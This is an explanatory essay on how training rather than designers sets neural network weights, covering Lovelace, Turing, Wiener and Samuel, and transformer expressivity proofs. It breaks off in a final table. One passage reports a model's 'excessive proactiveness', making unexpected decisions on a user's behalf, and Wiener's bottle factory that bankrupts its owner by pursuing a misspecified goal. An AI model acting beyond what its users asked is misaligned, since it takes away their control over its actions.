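# Learned weights, designers' limits and the opacity of neural networks

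## What the designer writes and what training adds

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Such networks recognise faces, play board games and write the replies of chatbots. A programmer writes each instruction in ordinary software, but a neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which are set by an automatic procedure called training, using examples.

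The idea goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a mathematical model of a nerve cell. Frank Rosenblatt built an early trainable version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. Backpropagation, the method behind nearly all current networks, became widely known through a letter to *Nature* by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). Networks are far larger now, but the division of work is much the same, with people designing the training procedure and the procedure setting the weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes this division: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge."

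### The parts of a network

A network takes in numbers and gives out numbers. A photograph goes in as the brightness of its pixels, and a sentence as code numbers for its words. The network's units, called neurons, sit in layers, and each connection from one layer to the next has a weight. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection and adds up the products. It then adds another adjustable number (the bias, which training treats like any other weight) and puts the total through a fixed curve, such as one that squeezes every number into the range between 0 and 1. The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. Without the curve, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

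A forward pass is one run from the input, through the "hidden" layers in the middle, to the output. The architecture is the network's fixed plan, which sets how many layers there are, what connects to what, and which curve is used.

Before training, the weights are usually small random numbers and the output is useless. To improve it, somebody has to say in numbers what "better" means. This is the training objective. A simple one is the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer, which training pushes down. Calculus gives, for each weight, a gradient: how fast the error would rise if that weight rose. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way, and then does it again, many times over:

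new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a number the designer picks, and it scales the step.

### One weight, worked through

The smallest case is y = w·x, which has one weight and no curve. Suppose the only example is x = 2 with the right answer 6, the weight starts at 1, and the learning rate is 0.1.

The forward pass gives 1 × 2 = 2, which is 4 below the target of 6, so the squared error is 16. As a function of the weight, the error is (2w − 6)² and its gradient is 4(2w − 6), which is −16 at w = 1. The gradient is negative, so a higher weight would lower the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6. On the next pass the output is 5.2, the squared error is 0.64 and the gradient is −3.2, so the weight moves to 2.92, and then to 2.984 on the pass after that. Each step removes four fifths of the remaining distance to 3.

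Nobody typed in the 3, but it follows from the example and the objective. If the weight starts at 10, it still goes to 3. If the right answer is changed to 8, it goes to 4. If the objective is changed, say by adding the square of the weight to the error as a penalty on large weights, it settles at 2.4. The learning rate affects how the weight reaches its final value but not the value itself, unless the rate is too big. At 0.3, the weight jumps from 1 to 5.8, then to −0.92, and swings wider each time. Whoever chose the example and the objective therefore also fixed the 3, without needing to know it or even be able to divide 6 by 2.

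With a second weight, the result of training also depends on the starting values. Let the output be (v + w)·x, with the same single example. Any pair of weights that adds up to 3 now has zero error. Gradient descent arrives at 1.5 and 1.5 from 0 and 0, but at 2 and 1 from 1 and 0, because both weights always get the same gradient and the gap between them stays the same. The data and the objective still fix the output for the example, but the starting numbers determine which pair produces it, and in practice those come from a random number generator. Large networks typically have many equally good settings of their weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) counts having more weights than the task strictly needs among the traits that put neural networks beyond the guarantees of classical learning theory.

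In a network with several layers, training also needs gradients for weights far from the output, where the error is measured. Backpropagation computes them in a second pass that runs from the output back towards the input. For each connection, it multiplies the rate at which the error changes as the receiving neuron's total input increases by the activation that the connection carries. In the one-weight model, those numbers were −8 and 2, which gives the gradient of −16 above.

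### The same job by hand and by training

One task is to tell whether a row of six inputs, each on or off, reads the same from both ends. A programmer would write something like "if the first equals the sixth, the second equals the fifth and the third equals the fourth, output 1; otherwise output 0." Anyone can check this rule, and the programmer could write it because they knew what symmetry is.

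Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to do the same job without giving it the rule. It had the six inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron, with 17 adjustable numbers including the biases. They started the weights at random values between −0.3 and 0.3 and ran through all 64 possible patterns 1,425 times, adjusting the weights after each sweep. The weights into one hidden neuron ended up at 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. The weights into the other were almost the same, with the signs reversed.

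The network works because mirror positions carry opposite weights, so a symmetrical pattern cancels to zero at both hidden neurons. Both have a negative bias, so they stay off, and the output neuron's positive bias turns it on. The weights must also keep any asymmetrical pattern from cancelling. Their sizes, 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, are roughly in the ratio 1:2:4, so the eight possible patterns on one half of the row produce eight different sums (roughly −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, in units of 3.6). Only the mirror image on the other half can bring the sum back to zero. Any other pattern turns on one of the two hidden neurons, and its weight of −8.8 to the output neuron keeps that neuron off.

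The programmer's rule compares the row pair by pair, while the trained network turns each half of the row into a number and checks whether the two numbers cancel. The two methods agree on every pattern. The 1 : 2 : 4 ratio in the network's weights came from training, not from anyone on the team.

This experiment shows nothing about new cases, since training had covered all 64 patterns. A second experiment in the same letter did test new cases, though only four. The network had to complete facts about two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. Given Colin and "aunt", for example, it had to name Colin's aunts. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it got the other four right. The features that the hidden neurons responded to are more interesting than this small test. One neuron responded mainly to whether a person was English or Italian, another to the person's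 generation, and another to the branch of the family. The input had a separate unit for each person and no information about generation or branch, so training had produced these features because they helped with the answers.

### Language models and their size

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, is trained by the same procedure on a far larger scale. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. Developers then train the model further on examples of good replies and on scores for its own outputs.

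The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes how one fully open model was trained, first on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code, and then in several further rounds. The last of these used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Training methods vary between models. For example, DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, used an objective called multi-token prediction, which also requires the model to predict tokens beyond the next one.

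In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to Kimi (2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which examined the released files, calls it the largest model with public weights at the time of writing. The model uses only about 104 billion of these weights for any given token, because its architecture routes each token through 16 of 896 blocks, or "experts". A person reading out one weight per second would need nearly 89,000 years to read the whole file, compared with 17 seconds for the symmetry network.

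### Who sets what

Simon and colleagues divide the ingredients of a deep learning system into architecture, data, task (the objective) and learning rule, which includes the starting weights and the learning rate. People choose all four. The same division applies to the one-weight model, the symmetry network of 1986 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two DeepSeek models.

| | One-weight model | Symmetry network | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
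|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (people choose) | y = w·x | 6 inputs, 2 hidden neurons, 1 output | A transformer, the standard design for language models |
| Data (people choose) | One example | All 64 patterns | 33 trillion tokens, then examples for particular skills |
| Objective (people choose) | Squared error | Squared error | Predicting coming tokens, later scores from reward models |
| Procedure (people choose) | Gradient descent from a weight of 1 | Gradient descent from a random start | Muon, a more elaborate update rule |
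| Weights (training sets) | 3 | 17 numbers | 1.6 trillion numbers |

What designers write and what training adds are harder to separate in practice than in a table. Designers can limit the values that weights take without choosing the values themselves. DeepSeek's engineers found that training often became numerically unstable when they stacked many layers with a certain kind of adjustable link between them. They fixed this by requiring the grid of numbers in each link to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to 1, which keeps signals from growing as they pass through. Training still picks the numbers within those limits. Designers can also put hand-written rules inside a trained network. In most of DeepSeek-V4's layers, trained weights help decide which experts handle a token, but in the first few, a fixed formula written by the engineers assigns the experts based on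 the token's code number.

The claim that people choose the data also needs qualifying. The designer of the one-weight model knows its training example, but with 33 trillion tokens, people choose sources and filters, and no one has read the resulting text. Outsiders often know even less because, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, most models with public weights come without their training text or the full recipe. Anyone can download the learned weights of such a model, but the company keeps the part that people wrote.

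### Three questions

This arrangement raises the question of whether a trained network stays within limits set by its makers. Judging from the one-weight model, it must, since the example and the objective determine the result. Kimi K3 is a harder case. Kimi lists "excessive proactiveness" among the model's known faults, meaning that it may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, and attributes this to training's emphasis on long, difficult tasks. The developers chose that emphasis but now advise users to restrain the resulting behaviour, so whether it fell within their limits depends on what "limit" means.

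The weights are hard to interpret even though researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient. Simon and colleagues write, "Nothing about the learning process is hidden." They attribute the difficulty to complexity and reject the word "opacity," which other writers use in several senses.

Rumelhart and colleagues put "know" in quotation marks when they wrote that a network can be said to "know" the family facts if it can produce the third term of each from the first two. Their definition is based only on performance, so it leaves open whether a neuron that tracks generations represents them in any fuller sense or only takes part in arithmetic that people find convenient to describe that way.

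People often confuse these questions, usually when they use the phrase "black box", but answering one reveals little about the others. A pocket calculator is better at long division than its designers, but engineers can account for every step and hardly anyone thinks it understands numbers. Nobody wrote the symmetry network's solution, yet the 1986 letter explains it completely in a single figure caption. The human brain is harder to interpret than either, but no one concludes from this that people understand nothing.

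## The argument that a machine can do only what its makers order

Long before anyone trained a neural network, people argued that no machine could surpass its makers, because it could do only what they told it to do. The usual authority for this view is Ada Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator* (1843). The notes are about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed but never finished. It was to take its instructions from punched cards. Lovelace had translated an account of the engine in French by the military engineer Luigi Menabrea, and she wrote her notes in close collaboration with Babbage.

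### What Lovelace wrote

The famous passage is in the last note, Note G, where Lovelace warned against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." She added that the engine could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate any truths, and that its purpose was to make available what people already knew.

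Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only", as Alan Turing (1950) pointed out in a footnote to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Her sentence means that the engine can carry out any procedure people can spell out. Adding "only" turns it into a restriction, so that the engine can do nothing people did not know how to order. Still, those who add the word are not far from her view. In Note A she called the engine's powers "co-extensive with our knowledge of the laws of analysis", which sets an upper bound as well as a lower one.

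In Lovelace's account, people must know the procedure but need not know the answer. In Note G she worked through the Bernoulli numbers, each of which can be calculated from the earlier ones. Once the operations are on the cards, the engine can continue through the sequence indefinitely. In Note F she suggested that people might invent arbitrary laws for a series and get results they "might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she expected little more from this than "philosophical amusement". She thought the engine might compose music if someone could express the relations between notes in a suitable form. She also conceded that the cards might contain wrong orders, which the engine would then execute without error.

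### Five meanings of "limit"

Lovelace accepted that the engine could produce results nobody had thought of and could be given bad orders, but she still held that it originates nothing. Her position is consistent because the claim that a machine stays within its makers' limits can mean at least five different things.

| The machine's behaviour is ... | Meaning | What would break the limit |
|---|---|---|
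| determined by its makers | It all follows from what they put in, together with the inputs that arrive later | Behaviour that has some other source |
| foreseeable by its makers | They can tell in advance what it will do | A result they could not have predicted |
| within their skill | It does no task better than they do | A calculator that beats its designer at long division |
| within the architecture they chose | It computes only what the fixed plan allows | Nothing, unless someone changes the plan |
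| intended by them | It does only what they wanted | An ordinary programming error |

Lovelace defends the determination reading, since the cards "compel the mechanism" to act as it does. She gives up the skill reading, because she thinks the engine would remove errors of calculation that people could hardly avoid. One of her examples is the motion of the moon, for which astronomers had published about 295 coefficients (numbers in the formula for its path). Fourteen of these differed in sign from one calculation to another, and only 101 of the rest agreed exactly. Her remark about wrong orders gives up the intention reading too.

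### Turing's two replies

Turing listed "Lady Lovelace's Objection" among nine objections to the idea that machines could think. He thought one of its better versions was the claim that a machine can never take people by surprise. He replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," mostly because he calculated in a hurry, for example by assuming that two voltages were equal without checking. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He answered that the same would be true of a surprise from a person or a book. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

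Turing's surprise at what machines did is by itself fairly weak evidence that they are unforeseeable, since he would have been surprised less often if he had been more careful. The same paper has a better example. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. Turing knew the program, which determined every answer, so he could have worked out each one given enough time, but an observer who saw only the replies could not. How foreseeable a machine is therefore depends on what the person predicting its behaviour knows and how long they have.

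Turing's other reply, at the end of the paper, does not depend on haste. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments, instead of programming an adult mind. The teacher, he wrote, "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although he might still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought the "only what we order" view looked strange once machines could learn. The symmetry network of 1986 fits his description well, because its teachers knew the right answers but had to inspect the weights to find out how the network produced them.

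Turing still held that a learning machine follows fixed rules. He asked how a machine's rules can change if they are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. His answer was that the basic rules stay fixed and learning changes only lesser, temporary ones, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. In a neural network, gradient descent is a basic rule, and it changes the weights. Turing did recommend giving a learning machine a random element, because trying things at random can be a good way to search for a solution. Its makers would not fully determine what a machine with truly random inputs does, but the inputs would add only chance, which people do not regard as originality.

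### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in the journal *Science* in May 1960. Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He held that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His main evidence was a checkers (draughts) program that Arthur Samuel had developed at IBM.

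One type of game-playing program gives each possible move a score. It measures a few factors, such as pieces won or lost and how freely the pieces can move, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results, much as a neuron does. In the simplest programs the weights stay the same, and opponents find the play rigid. A learning program stops from time to time to review past games and look for the weights that best distinguish wins from losses.

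Suppose a program must choose between two moves. One wins a piece but loses three units of mobility, and the other wins nothing but gains two units. With a weight of 6 on pieces and 1 on mobility, the moves score 3 and 2, so the program takes the piece. If a run of losses lowers the weight on pieces to 4, the scores become 1 and 2, and the program chooses the other move. The programmer wrote the factors and the rule for changing the weights, but the new weight of 4 came from the results of the games.

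According to Wiener, the checkers programs were markedly better than their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. This refutes the skill reading but not the determination reading, because the winning weights followed from the factors, the learning rule and the games. If someone restarted the program with the same weights and played the same moves against it, it would make the same replies and arrive at the same new weights, as long as nothing random was involved.

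The argument also held when read as a claim about architecture. The program could change the weights on its factors but could not add a factor, and it used one strategy for the whole game. Wiener blamed the single strategy for the program's clumsy play in the endgame, when few pieces remain and getting into position matters more than attacking. He suggested working out a separate policy for that stage, which would mean changing the design.

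Wiener also claimed that such programs escape their maker's "completely effective control". This does not follow from the checkers results, because an author can still switch off or rewrite a program that beats him. Wiener makes a better argument in the rest of the article. He granted that people may be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they build "sooner or later". But a fast machine may finish its task long before then, so the understanding would come too late to prevent harm. He therefore argued only that people may not foresee a machine's behaviour in time, and left open whether they could foresee everything if they had unlimited time.

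Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In passages reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer specified.

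Samuel's loss to his own checkers program doesn't contradict his argument, because the loss was evidence only about skill, and he was defending a claim about what determines the program's behavior. His phrase about subsidiary intentions also fits the checkers case well. He may never have thought of valuing pieces less, but he wanted the program to win and wrote the rule that turned this aim into new weights.

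Samuel and Wiener disagree more directly about intention. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output that bankrupts its owner by making a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy. Everything the factory did followed from the owner's instruction, so by Samuel's definition the unsold bottles are a subsidiary intention of the owner. On that definition, nothing a working machine does can be unintended, and the claim that machines do only what people intend is true only because of how Samuel defined the word. If "intended" means what the owner actually wanted, the factory is a counterexample. Wiener advised making sure that the purpose put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

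Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he described the subject as "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified". The later judgment was about how computers had turned out by 1981. It does not answer the point about the bottle factory, which holds whether or not any real factory has gone wrong in this way.

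Samuel's slogan also leaves open who puts the material in. He supplied the factors and the rule, but opponents supplied many of the moves the program learned from. Outsiders supply far more of what goes into a language model. Millions of people wrote the training text, and the developers have read very little of it. The determination reading still holds if "what the makers put in" includes everything they let in, but it then no longer means that the makers had any particular output in mind, or even that they knew what they were putting in.

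### Whether determination rules out originality

Many people take determination to be the deepest of the five limits. The argument is that everything a machine does follows from causes it did not choose, such as its design and training, and that a machine does not originate whatever follows entirely from such causes. The conclusion is that machines originate nothing.

The middle step also applies to people. A person does not choose their genes, first language or schoolteachers either. If these causes, together with later experience, fix what someone does, the same argument implies that people originate nothing. Turing made this point when he asked who could be certain that his original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

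Samuel saw the parallel and rejected it. He wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines do. His argument therefore depends on the claim that people's will is not mechanical in this way, which no fact about checkers programs could support. According to Judith Grabiner (1986), this pattern is common. In *Computers and the Nature of Man*, she argues that the real controversy about artificial intelligence is about the nature of people. She reviews three philosophical disputes and finds that each is about whether people would turn out to be machines if a machine could match their abilities.

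A better defence of the difference between people and machines does not need a special human will. Genes and teachers shape people, but nobody designs a person's brain or writes the rules by which it learns. A programmer designs the machine and chooses its objective to get a certain kind of behaviour. Although a person's aims also have causes, only the machine's are derived from a designer's. This is probably the strongest reading of Samuel's remark about subsidiary intentions.

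The best reply is that setting a goal does not make someone the author of the solution. A mathematician who works on a problem set by an employer still originates the proof. Parents who planned every detail of a child's education to raise a composer would not have written the child's music, however well the plan worked. If someone else's purpose does not take credit away from the mathematician or the composer, it is hard to see why it must do so for a machine. There may be other reasons to deny that a machine originates anything, such as that it does not understand what it produces, but these are separate from the argument that its makers determine what it does.

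### Originating and surprising

Sylvie Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, accuses Turing of changing the subject. Lovelace wrote that the engine could not originate anything, but Turing answered a claim about surprise, which she never mentioned. Either can occur without the other. A rainbow can surprise people although it has no ambition to be original, and a friend's original theorem may surprise nobody who knows the friend.

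Lovelace's own text supports this charge. She had accepted that the engine might give results nobody would have thought of obtaining, so she would hardly have withdrawn her claim on hearing that computers surprised Turing. In his defence, Turing called the surprise version a "variant" of her objection and returned to the original when he discussed learning machines. But in a BBC broadcast the following year, which Delacroix quotes, he came close to equating the two. He said that if a program led to something interesting that its makers had not anticipated, he would be inclined to say the machine had originated something.

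Delacroix has a much stricter standard for originating something. She separates trivial surprises, which arise because people cannot store or calculate everything, from surprises that make people rethink something. She also separates operational autonomy, such as that of a pupil who has mastered long division, from creative autonomy, which is the ability to question and change the rules. For her, originating something means interpreting a shared web of expectations and challenging it while remaining intelligible to the people who share it. When the Go program AlphaGo played "move 37", experts reconsidered their strategy. Delacroix says that the experts, not AlphaGo, originated something, because they did the interpreting.

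Delacroix's account has an advantage over Samuel's because it does not require people to be free of prior causes. She accepts that history shapes people's beliefs and norms, but holds that people can still change its course. She distinguishes people from machines by their ability to interpret, not by whether their actions are determined. Her account is weakest in its evidence that machines lack this ability. She was judging the systems of 2021, and she does not say what would show that a later system had acquired it, though she doubts that any test based on a game could capture it.

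### The Lovelace Test

Other philosophers and computer scientists have tried to turn Lovelace's objection into a test. They were criticizing Turing's own proposal, now called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, 2001) objects that this rewards trickery, since programmers can fool a judge with shallow manipulation of symbols. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) restates their worry that a convincing performance may show only how cunning the programmers are.

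To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must produce something creative in a way its designer cannot explain, according to Research & Development World. Lifeboat Foundation's *Machines with Minds?* stresses that programs often give unexpected results, so the test depends on whether the programmer can explain the result afterwards. This is harder for a machine to pass than a test of whether the programmer predicted the result. The surprises Turing got from his hurried guesses about voltages would not count, because he could later find his mistake. Delacroix nevertheless groups the test with Turing's approach, since both judge originality by what people know about the output.

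Whether a trained network passes the test depends on what counts as an explanation. The designers of a language model can explain how training set the weights, and they can list every multiplication and addition that led to a given sentence. If such a list is enough, no ordinary network will pass. If an explanation must be something a person can follow that shows why the network gave this output and not another, then the symmetry network fails, because Rumelhart and colleagues gave such an explanation. Large language models would often pass, because nobody has one for most of their outputs.

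But neural networks would then also meet the condition about explanation when they make a silly mistake that their designers cannot account for. Such a mistake fails the test only because the output must also be creative, which the judge has to decide separately. The computer scientist Mark Riedl objected, as Research & Development World reports, that the original test has no clear or measurable parameters. He proposed a version, Lovelace 2.0, in which the evaluator sets defined constraints and does not have to judge whether the result is surprising.

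Passing would not refute the determination reading either, because a network that its makers cannot explain may still follow entirely from what they put in. The result depends on what the makers know. If Wiener was right that people can eventually understand any machine they build, every pass is temporary. A network could fail a year after passing because researchers had worked out its method, even if none of its weights had changed.

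## What the architecture lets a network compute

The reading of "limit" that concerns architecture is the easiest of the five to settle by proof. For some tasks, a short argument shows that no choice of weights would let a given architecture do the task.

### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the task of answering 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. A single-layer perceptron with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 if it is not. To get all four cases right, the three numbers must satisfy four inequalities:

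- both inputs off, answer 0: b ≤ 0
- only the first on, answer 1: w₁ + b > 0
- only the second on, answer 1: w₂ + b > 0
- both on, answer 0: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No values of w₁, w₂ and b can satisfy both, so a single-layer perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or, however long anyone trains it.

One hidden layer is enough to fix this. One hidden neuron turns on when x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is above zero, which happens when at least one input is on. A second turns on when x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is above zero, which happens only when both inputs are on. The output neuron has a weight of 1 for the first, a weight of −1 for the second, and a bias of −0.5. Its totals for the four cases are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so it outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0.

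The 1986 symmetry task contains the same problem. If the four middle inputs stay at 0, the network must output 1 when the first and last inputs match and 0 when they differ, which is exclusive-or with the answers reversed. Rumelhart and colleagues could not have trained a network without hidden neurons to do the symmetry task.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) made limits of this kind famous. It showed that networks without a trainable hidden layer cannot compute exclusive-or, though people sometimes remember the proof as applying to all neural networks. McCulloch and Pitts had already argued in 1943 that networks of their model neurons could perform any logical function. In 1969 researchers still lacked a good way to train the hidden layer, so the problem was learnability (whether training finds suitable weights) rather than expressivity (whether suitable weights exist).

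### Universal approximation

In 1989, George Cybenko proved that networks with a single hidden layer can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function on a limited range. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a similar result the same year. In Cybenko's version, f is a continuous function of several inputs, each between 0 and 1, and ε is any tolerance above zero. Then there are some number N of hidden neurons and some weights for which

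G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

stays within ε of f(x) for every x in the range. Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the α's are the weights from the hidden neurons to the output.

The one-input case shows why this works. A large weight makes the S-curve so steep that it is almost a step. Adding up many steps, some up and some down, gives a staircase that can follow any continuous curve. If the curve's slope stays between -1 and 1, about 50 steps of width 0.02 will keep the staircase within 0.01 of it.

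The theorem gives no useful value for N. Extending the staircase method to six inputs means dividing the range into 50⁶ cells, or about 15.6 billion. Many functions need far fewer neurons than this, but the theorem does not show which ones. It also proves only that good weights exist, not that gradient descent will find them or that a limited set of examples is enough to identify them.

It also doesn't cover inputs outside the range. Suppose a network of this kind matches x² to within 0.01 between 0 and 1. Each σ stays between 0 and 1, so the network's output can never exceed the sum of the absolute values of its α's. As x grows, the output levels off while x² keeps rising. Adding neurons can widen the range, but no finite number of them can match x² for every x.

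### One pass through a transformer

Cybenko's theorem assumes a fixed number of inputs, but a language model has to handle texts of very different lengths with the same weights. Theorists therefore ask which tasks one set of weights can still do without error as the input gets longer.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token. In every layer, a mechanism called attention gives each position a weighted average of the numbers at other positions, and a small network then processes the result at each position separately. All positions go through a layer at the same time, so a longer text requires more computation in each layer but no extra layers.

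This resembles a circuit of logic gates with a fixed depth, where depth means the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results from this comparison. The most important class of tasks is TC0. A task is in TC0 if circuits of a fixed depth can do it for inputs of any length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. The circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as majority gates, which turn on when more than half of their inputs are on. TC0 includes addition, multiplication and sorting.

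Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in TC0 in one forward pass. They let the number of bits in each number grow with the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough to store the position of any token but not a whole long text.

Such proofs work by replacing each part of a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth. The circuits include majority gates because attention has to average over all positions. Since the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole stack is fixed too. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to precision far higher than is practical.

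These results describe what happens as input length grows without bound. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may still solve a hard problem easily when the input is short. The results also deal mainly with exact solutions, so a model could be right nearly every time without contradicting them.

### Following a series of swaps

Suppose five balls, numbered 1 to 5, stand in a row, and a text lists three swaps: positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4. The row changes from 1 2 3 4 5 to 3 2 1 4 5, then to 3 2 5 4 1, and finally to 3 4 5 2 1, with ball 5 in third position.

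Someone who reads the swaps in order only has to remember the current row, which is one of 120 possible orders. A recurrent network can work the same way, because it carries numbers forward from each token to the next. A transformer cannot spend one layer on each swap when there are more swaps than layers, but it could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds and 1,024 take ten, so the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, though slowly.

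A cleverer method might need only a fixed number of rounds. Such a method exists for two balls, because the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and a TC0 circuit can count. Nobody knows whether one exists for five balls. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that the five-ball task is among the hardest in a class called NC1, whose circuits have gates with at most two inputs and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If TC0 circuits could do this task, they could do everything in NC1. Most theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it.

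Merrill and colleagues show that the same structure is present in following chess moves, running simple program code and keeping track of who holds what in a story. Researchers can convert any other task of this kind into one about rearranging objects, so *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses rearrangements as a model system.

In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, a one-layer recurrent network learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, while transformers with a fixed number of layers did not. Several state-space models, a newer design that people had expected to behave like recurrent networks, also failed. The team proved that these models, too, are confined to TC0. The transformers and state-space models also struggled with some easier versions of the task that the conjecture does not rule out, so limited expressivity cannot fully explain the failures.

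Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed by construction that 4 log₂ n + 5 layers, with the logarithm rounded up, are enough for an input of length n. That is 25 layers for 32 swaps, 45 for 1,024 and 85 for about a million. They then trained transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements and recorded how far into a sequence the best models stayed at least 95% accurate. The line they fitted implies about 23 rearrangements for a model with 6 layers and about 310 for one with 24. Roughly five extra layers doubled the length a model could handle, while doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven rearrangements.

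In this case, training found weights close to what the theory allows. That is unusual, and the task was chosen to test the theory. The result also makes the limit look less severe than "transformers cannot track state" suggests, because a modest increase in depth is enough to handle much longer inputs.

### What written steps add

A chatbot can usually write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, instead of answering in one forward pass. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass. In the swap task, it can write out the row after every swap. Each new row depends only on the previous row and the next swap, so the work per row stays small however long the series is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that, without written steps, accuracy on a version of this task mostly stayed near 20%, the rate for guessing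 one of five numbers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that such steps add very little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, transformers can do everything a finite automaton can. A finite automaton reads its input once and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in, so it can handle the swaps. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

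The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time by fixed rules. The transformer has no tape, but each token it writes can record the machine's state, the symbol written and the direction of movement. To read the current symbol, attention adds up the earlier movements to get the machine's position on the tape, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote. With no cap on the number of steps, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine.

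The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a small change to how standard transformers rescale their numbers. The result also concerns which weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably be impractical.

Several later papers examine which kind of extra computation matters. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, replaced the written steps with blank tokens. Blank tokens give a pass more room for intermediate results but no more sequential steps, and transformers with a polynomial number of blank tokens compute exactly TC0. Repeating a block of layers adds sequential steps, and transformers with both blank tokens and enough repetition can go well beyond TC0 if the usual conjectures in complexity theory hold. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds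 that the result for blank tokens hardly depends on the type of attention or the width of the model. With a constant number of bits of precision, however, padded transformers reach only AC0, the smaller class without majority gates.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that letting a network write slightly more steps always makes some new problem solvable, provided there are at least as many steps as input tokens. For an input of n tokens, for example, some problem is solvable with about n^1.01 steps but not with any fixed multiple of n. Combining earlier results directly would have shown only that n⁹ steps can solve problems that n steps cannot. The proof rests on a classical theorem about Turing machines and needs no unproved conjecture, which is rare in this field.

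| Claim about transformers, for inputs of any length | Status |
|---|---|
| One pass with logarithmic precision stays within TC0 | Proved |
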